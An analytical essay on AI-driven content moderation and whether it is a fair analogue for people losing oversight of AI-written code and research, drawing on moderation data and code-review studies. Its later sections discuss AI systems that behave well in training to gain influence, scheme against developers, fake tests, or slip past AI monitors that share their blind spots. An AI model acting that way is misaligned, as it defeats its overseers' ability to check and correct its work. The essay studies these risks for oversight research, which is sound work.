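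Software can also be more consistent. If two reviewers each have an even chance of removing a borderline joke, two users who post it will get different results half the time. A single model with fixed settings will usually treat them alike, which seems fairer, though it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases.

In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) accepts that human and AI moderation both have serious problems, but blames Meta for building services too large to manage. Douek doubts that smaller platforms would help much, because the total volume of speech would keep growing.

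### What individual users can lose

A low error rate is little comfort to someone who has wrongly lost an account. Douek points out that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision, but a user can reasonably ask for less, such as a chance to explain the post to a person who can reverse the decision. The explanation may contain facts no model had, for example that a threatening sentence was quoted from a play.

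In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek, Klonick (2023) objects to treating individual review and system-level oversight as alternatives, because single cases are part of the system. Klonick warns that dismissing them could undo the procedural protections users have won, and adds that scholars had described moderation as a system long before Douek did. Klonick and Douek are closer than the dispute suggests, since Douek accepts that individual errors can be early signs of a wider failure.

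System-level oversight includes audits, impact assessments and staff who work separately from departments with conflicting goals. Waldman (2022), in *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm*, broadly agrees with Douek but warns that companies may adopt these measures for show.

EFF's eight demands from July 2026 combine both approaches. EFF wants companies to:

- use automation to help human moderators instead of replacing them
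- disclose when and how they use it
- audit it regularly for bias
- have people decide appeals promptly, with the user's explanation in front of them
- assess the effect of moderation on human rights and publish the results
- check that outside vendors follow the same principles.

It also asks lawmakers not to mandate automated moderation, and not to dictate platforms' design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

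A platform can meet the demand for human appeals even if people review a very small share of cases. If users contest 1% of removals, people could decide every appeal and still see only 1% of what the platform removed. EFF's first demand, which is for people to interpret context and handle sensitive cases before any appeal, is harder to meet when people review so little.

Small languages are a good reason to worry about automated moderation, but human review as platforms have practised it isn't clearly better for them. EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that software meant to detect terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, though that figure is several years old and is weak evidence about current models. EFF also cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for languages such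 as Kiswahili and Maghrebi Arabic, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who spoke them. A platform with one Maltese reviewer already had little human control over Maltese posts. A good language model could improve moderation of those posts, but the platform would still need Maltese speakers to check whether it had.

Local knowledge is also hard to replace. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, captioned "6 million" with a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. New America, a US think tank, describes white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. Someone who knows a community may quickly spot a code that a model may not recognize until someone explains it.

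### Where new labels come from

Ordinary review used to produce training data as a by-product. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that Meta loses this source of data as it gives up human moderation.

Suppose a new code word appears in one of every 2,000 cases in a queue. Reviewers who see 1,000 cases a day will see it 50 times in 100 days. If they see only a random 100 a day, collecting 50 examples takes 1,000 days, by which time the word may have gone out of use. If the model classifies these posts as harmless with high confidence and refers only low-confidence cases, reviewers may never see the word.

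Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, distinguish two kinds of change. If *x* is a post and *y* is the correct decision about it, then:

- the mix of posts, *p*(*x*), changes when people adopt new slang or discuss a new event
- the correct decision for the same post, *p*(*y* | *x*), changes when a platform or government changes the rules.

A rule change can immediately make old labels wrong. When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, some of its earlier removals became bad examples of what to remove. With a language model, staff can handle a rule change by editing the prompt. New slang is harder to handle this way because staff have to notice it before they can explain it.

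*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining by comparing each post with a library of earlier cases. People still have to label the first cases and update affected labels when the rules change. Moderators also check samples of newly logged cases, and a batch can join the library if they agree with at least 95% of the labels they check.

That check is more reliable with a larger sample. If 10% of a batch's labels are wrong, the batch has a 39% chance of passing when moderators check 20 cases, but only a 6% chance when they check 100. A platform could therefore save money by checking fewer cases without changing its stated 95% standard, but more wrong labels would enter the library and influence later decisions.

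*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a general machine-learning framework, normally allows retraining only when drift is confirmed, the current model has got worse, and new labels are available. Without recent labels, it is also hard to tell whether a moderation model has got worse.

A platform can pay for the labels it no longer gets from ordinary review. At thirty seconds each, labelling 1,000 posts a week in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. Some of the posts should be chosen at random, and others should come from user reports and groups that track new slang. This is cheap compared with reviewing every case, so a platform that cuts reviewers can still get enough labels if it budgets for them.

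### How quickly classifiers go stale

Older classifiers could get noticeably worse within months. Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 17,000. The researchers divided the data into four-month periods, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. Performance could fall quickly as the training data aged, and classifiers trained before the pandemic did much worse on comments written during it.

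Florio and colleagues, whose results the German study summarises, trained two models on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. Over six months of test data starting in September 2018, the models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.227 and 0.284. *HALTT* (2026) reports that studies consistently find that hate speech classifiers perform much worse on text from well outside their training period.

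The evidence on language models is less clear. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 posts to 0.60 in 2022 posts. But GPT-4o's training data ran until October 2023, later than any of the posts, so old training data can't easily explain the fall.

Most of the drop in GPT-4o's F1 score probably came from a change in the test posts, since F1, like precision, falls when violations become rarer. One small model never caught a hateful post. If it labelled every post harmless, its scores imply that the hateful share of the test posts fell from about 50% to 30%. On that assumption, GPT-4o caught around 80% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 30% to 36%.

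The researchers' second test is better evidence about new words. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9.4% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%. Perspective, an older moderation tool from Google's parent company, changed its verdict on only 2.9%, so larger or newer models were not always more stable.

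Models that did well on standard hate speech benchmarks didn't reliably do well on either test. A platform that chooses a model by its score on an old benchmark may therefore learn little about how the model will handle next year's slang. All of these models are older than Meta's Muse Spark, and how quickly the newest models become outdated in moderation is still unknown.

### How to tell whether control is real

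The following observations would help show whether people still control a system whose individual decisions they rarely see:

| Control | Sign that it works | Sign that it is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Staff revise a rule after finding posts it handles badly, and errors on similar posts fall | Rules change only after bad publicity |
| Labelling | New human labels arrive every month in every language | Most labels are years old or come from the model itself |
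| Setting thresholds | A log shows who approved each change and how many extra mistakes they expected | Removals jump after an update and nobody can say who approved it |
| Auditing samples | Auditors catch most planted mistakes and then recheck similar decisions | Internal error rates stay low while outside tests find many more mistakes |
| Handling referred cases | Reviewers can overrule the model, and random checks find few cases that it should have referred | Users and staff can't reach anyone able to correct a decision |
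| Shutting a system off | Staff switch the model off for one rule as a drill, and reviewers keep up | Nobody has tried, or a drill leaves a growing backlog |

Two past incidents suggest that people can still step in when moderation goes wrong. Meta says the bug that more than doubled its false positives in late 2025 did so only very briefly, and the account of No Kings, a national protest movement, was back after about 90 minutes. But No Kings gets attention that most users don't, so equally quick corrections for ordinary accounts would be better evidence.

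The Oversight Board may be able to see more. It reports in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry. It sees fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less harm to reviewers as possible benefits, but warns that language models can be biased, invent things and misread sarcasm or coded language.

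In October 2026 the Board asked the public how platforms should send cases to people, handle appeals, and test and audit these models. It had already called for independent oversight during Meta's transition. Because the Board's access is confidential, outsiders will depend on the evidence it publishes.

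## Whether content moderation is a fair analogue for losing oversight of AI work

AI systems now write software and carry out research, and some researchers fear that people will lose oversight of this work as they hand over more of it. Content moderation has a longer public record of this kind of handover than most fields. How useful that record is for understanding AI work depends on how similar moderation is to that work.

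### The worry about unchecked work

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on human feedback, described one version of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as less crime. People will therefore give AI systems measurable proxies for what they want. As the systems get better at raising the score, a higher score becomes a less reliable sign of progress toward the real goal. For example, a police force that aims for fewer complaints might at first prevent crime, but later find it easier to hide its failures and suppress the complaints.

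People can correct bad proxies for a while, but Christiano expects the systems to become too complex for people to fix directly by reasoning. There may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

A simple version of this has already happened in moderation. When Facebook cut back appeals in 2020, Instagram restored far fewer posts, which could have looked like an improvement in accuracy.

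The second half of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system might behave well during training and testing because good behaviour earns it more influence. If it could outthink the people watching it, they would need automated defences, which could also start seeking influence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers, who can object or refuse. Replacing the workers weakens both kinds of influence. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may also lose out to competitors that don't.

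Kulveit and colleagues list content moderation among the ways people deliberately steer culture. On their account, automated moderation is both an analogy for the loss of human influence they fear and a small example of it, although people still write the rules.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That objection matters more for forecasts about whole societies than for the question of who checks AI work, because existing models have already changed who does the checking.

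### The argument in four premises

Several authors have compared moderation with AI safety, mostly to draw lessons for companies. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams to recommend building safety in from the start and disclosing failures. A former member of Meta's generative AI team writes in *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that the job felt like repeating fifteen years of moderation decisions at high speed. Members of the Oversight Board offer AI companies similar lessons in *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*, published by Tech Policy Press.

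*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) comes closer to the question of who checks the work. It treats approving an AI agent's actions and judging borderline posts as the same problem of allocating limited human attention.

None of these works sets out the full argument that moderation shows in advance how people could lose oversight of AI work. A reconstruction might run as follows:

1. The human-reviewed share of moderation decisions fell because volume outgrew the reviewers.
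2. The causes, which were cost, speed and scale, also apply to work done by AI.
3. Mistakes among the decisions and posts that nobody reviewed went largely unseen.
4. Moderation and AI work are alike in the ways that matter here.

If all four are true, people will probably check a shrinking share of AI work and miss many of its mistakes.

### Did volume outgrow the reviewers?

Content moderation is only partly a fair analogue for losing oversight of AI work. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* notes that machines now make most moderation decisions, but growth in the number of removals explains only some of the change. It drove most of the fall in TikTok's human share until 2025, but the share then kept falling while total removals were flat, and Meta gave its language models requests that human reviewers had been handling.

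In these later cases, the companies replaced people with software they considered good enough. That makes the worry broader, because an AI developer could cut human review even if its models produced no more work than before. It also makes the outcome less inevitable, since a company that chose to cut its reviewers can choose to hire them again. *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* objects that platforms' size is often used to justify automating moderation, when it isn't clear that platforms should automate it even if they could do so well.

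### Do the same causes apply to AI work?

Cost probably matters even more for AI work than for content moderation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose developers each used $856 worth of the coding tool Claude Code in April 2026, or about $19 for each change they submitted.

Suppose an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. Writing a change by hand takes four hours and reviewing it takes half an hour, so review accounts for $50 of the $450 total, or 11%. If an AI tool writes the change for $20 after the engineer spends half an hour instructing it, the total falls to $120 and review accounts for 42% of it. Review still costs $50, but cutting it to save money is now much more tempting.

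The volume of AI work is also growing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Human code review is already the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that heavy human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of using agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

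Outside reviewers raised a similar concern about Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly work against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) records their objection that the company had assumed effective human oversight without demonstrating it. They thought review capacity was unlikely to keep up with AI output, and that growing trust in AI would reduce scrutiny.

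Sending people more cases to check can reduce the number of harmful actions they catch. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, and software can flag 100 risky ones, including 18 of the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees only those 100 might catch 90% of the harmful actions among them, or about 16. If the reviewer has to approve all 500 and catches only 40% of the harmful ones because of fatigue, the total falls to eight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* finds the same pattern in a model built on scored actions, where safety peaks when people see only some of the cases. This result comes from a model rather than real reviewers, so the best number of cases to send them is unknown.

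Reviewers may also get worse at the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automation weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires. People who approve one prompt after another stop reading the prompts closely. A moderator who confirms a proposed removal every four seconds is in a similar position.

AI developers have more reason than platforms to keep checking ordinary code, because a software company loses customers when its products break, whereas wrongly removing a post mostly harms the user. They have less incentive to catch mistakes that mostly harm outsiders, such as a flawed safety test that lets a company release a dangerous model on time.

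### Did the mistakes go unseen?

Outsiders couldn't see most moderation errors, because appeals reveal only some wrongful removals and very few of the harmful posts that stay up.

But the companies could estimate their error rates from samples, and Meta did so for years before it published the results. So the moderation record is better evidence that companies can keep mistakes out of public view than that automation makes mistakes impossible to measure.

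Less human review also does not necessarily mean more mistakes. If Meta is right that its language models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers did, decisions improved while people reviewed fewer of them. The argument can then still support a warning about losing oversight, but it needs separate evidence that outcomes will get worse.

### Where moderation and AI work differ

AI work is harder to oversee than posts on social networks. People still write most of the posts, and software replaces the person who checks them. A user whose post is removed at least knows what it said and meant. But when a model writes code or an analysis and another model reviews it, the work can go into use without anyone knowing what it contains.

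Using one model to review another's work also makes shared mistakes more likely. Suppose a model writes 1,000 changes to a program, 50 of them with a serious defect. A reviewer who works independently and catches 80% of defects will miss ten. If a reviewing model misses 30 of the defects because it has the same blind spots as the writing model, and catches 80% of the other 20, it will miss 34 in total. *Governing AI Agents* adds that if AI monitors encourage people to rely more on agents, a failure could do lasting damage. However, AI developers have one advantage over platforms because they can retrain the model that made the mistakes.

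#### Long and connected work

A reviewer can judge many posts in under a minute each, without looking at any others. AI models now take on much longer tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. In that time, a person could check 1,920 posts at thirty seconds each.

A mistake in a long project can also ruin all the work that depends on it. If software moderates 100 posts with a 1% error rate, it will get one wrong on average, without affecting the others. If a research project has 100 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of an error that spoils the result, the project has a 63% chance of failing (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Someone who checked a random sample of steps might correctly estimate the error rate at 1% and still badly misjudge how likely the result is to be right.

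Some AI work, however, is easier to check than a post. People can run a program or have a computer verify a proof, but they have no comparable test for whether a joke is hateful. Such tests help only if they are good and the model doesn't tamper with them. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume code is correct because it passes its tests, and Bodkin and colleagues mention AI coding agents that faked tests.

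#### Complaints and adversaries

Users often contest moderation decisions, but AI work may affect nobody who would know to complain. Customers notice when an app crashes, but nobody is alerted if a model leaves out a comparison that would have changed a research finding. In this respect, faulty AI work is more like a harmful post that stays up than a harmless post that a platform removes, so there is reason to expect even less feedback about AI work than about moderation.

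The adversaries in content moderation are mostly outsiders, such as spammers and propagandists who change their posts to get past the software. Nothing in the moderation record suggests that the software itself was trying to deceive the platform. Most AI work has no outside adversary, which should make it easier to check. But a model that tries to pass its checks without doing the work properly would be much harder to check, because it produces the evidence that reviewers rely on. Moderation offers almost no evidence about the influence-seeking systems described in the second half of Christiano's essay.

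#### Stakes and disclosure

Most moderation mistakes are small, and the platform can restore a post it wrongly removed. But a wrongful account closure can destroy a business, and a missed threat can lead to violence. Mistakes in AI development can be harder to undo. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect, and that fixing it requires expensive retraining.

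A loss of oversight is worse when the stakes are higher, but it should also be less likely. A company that lets software remove spam unchecked may still have several people examine a change to its security systems. Meta, for example, plans to keep people involved in its most consequential decisions. The small share of ordinary removals that people review is therefore poor evidence of how carefully companies will check their most dangerous work.

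Moderation is also unusually visible because of the Digital Services Act, without which outsiders would have far fewer figures, though the current ones are inconsistent. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measures of how much of their research AI does, but Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI company that publishes measures of how well its staff understand that work. Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. By its definition, a person supervises and approves such work but doesn't have to understand it. Oversight could therefore decline further in AI development than in moderation before the public noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which could reduce this problem.

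### Code review as a second test

Code review is a closer analogue than content moderation for losing oversight of AI work, because AI also writes much of the code. A developer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that a colleague usually reads before they become part of the program.

He et al. followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests merged into the company's code. Staff reached the target in the tenth month. By then, the total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

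The table scales the results to 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming that the study's approximate starting percentages apply to those months.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The share of pull requests reviewed by people fell from 89% to 68%, even though people reviewed more than twice as many as before. The number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The share fell because the number of pull requests grew faster than human review, whereas TikTok's recent decline came mostly from people handling fewer cases.

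Reviews also became less detailed. Roughly four-fifths of the additional human reviews in the table were approvals without a written comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but the company's capacity for detailed review seems to have been fairly fixed.

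The added volume also affected code that AI didn't write. After the target took effect, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers seem to have spread their attention more thinly across all pull requests.

#### What happened to quality

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, which suggests they were simply busier. The difference between the two effects was only 0.3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

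Like appeals, these measures count only mistakes that someone noticed and acted on, so they miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's target was no better, since it recorded the increase in merged pull requests but not the loss of human review. This is a mild case of the gap between proxy and goal that Christiano described, although checks by He and colleagues suggest that developers did more real work instead of just splitting it into smaller pieces.

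The company was also unusual. It did not limit spending on AI tools, had many new software projects and pushed its staff to use AI, so review could decline more slowly elsewhere.

#### Open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 open-source software collections from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. People continued to review around 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but by June 2026 they wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the figure was 36%.

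Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. If total volume grew at the same rate, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or up to 30% more, for nearly three times as much code. A company that tracked only the share of pull requests reviewed would have seen little change.

Reviewers may have been just as careful even though they left fewer comments. AI-written code may be more verbose, which would lower the number of comments per line, and automated tools may catch some problems before a person reviews the code.

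Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of pull requests, apparently with automation. People reviewed under 30% of those pull requests, compared with about 50% for such accounts in early 2024. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate was 40%, so part of the fall came from a change in which projects the data covered. As with Google Shopping in the EU database, a few large contributors can change the overall share even when everyone else works as before.

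#### Inside the AI companies

Neither dataset covers the leading AI companies' private code, where a loss of oversight might matter most. The evidence from inside these companies is mostly anecdotal. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, but that doesn't show how often or how closely a person also reads the changes.

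### What the analogy can support

Moderation supports the modest prediction that once companies trust a cheaper reviewer, they can move most routine checking away from people within a few years, even if volume stops growing. The code-review data make this more plausible for AI work, and they also show that reviews can become less thorough without the review rate falling.

When Facebook lost reviewers in 2020, it also lost its prevalence figures and appeals. An AI developer that relies on the same few engineers to review code, investigate failures and design tests could similarly lose several safeguards at once if it cut their numbers or they stopped reading the code.

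The analogy gives no basis for predicting how far human review of AI work will fall, or whether the work will get worse. It is weakest for high-stakes projects, because most of the moderation data describe small, reversible decisions.

Figures on human review by level of risk would be a good test of the analogy. If AI companies reviewed far less of their routine code but kept reading every change to security and training systems, moderation would be a poor guide to the work that matters most. The analogy would be much stronger if review of those changes fell as fast as review of routine code.

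Planting defects for reviewers to find could show whether the loss of human review matters. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to have an AI system try to sabotage research and see whether the usual oversight catches it. If automated reviewers caught as many hidden defects as skilled people did, including defects unlike those the automated reviewers were trained on, a low human share of review would be less worrying.

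Bodkin and colleagues' own proposal is to test people's understanding. In a comprehension audit, outside experts choose a piece of work and ask the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. A failure would block any release that depends on the work until the staff had fixed the problem. If a fraction *f* of all such work would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability *d* is:

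number of audits = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

With a 10% failure rate, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. That is enough to warn of a problem but not to estimate the failure rate precisely. If two of the 22 failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%.

Bodkin and colleagues expect 22 audits of AI work to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours each. Rechecking 1,000 removed posts at thirty seconds each would take about eight hours. Random sampling works for both moderation and AI work, but it takes far more time when each item is a large project. No AI company has yet tried these audits, and a high pass rate could mean either that staff understand the work or that the audits are too easy.

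Another useful sign would be how old serious defects are when companies find them. If companies increasingly found them months after release, while the share of changes they quickly undid stayed flat, that would suggest mistakes were building up unnoticed. If companies still found them as early as before, despite reading much less of the code, the comparison with moderation would be much weaker.
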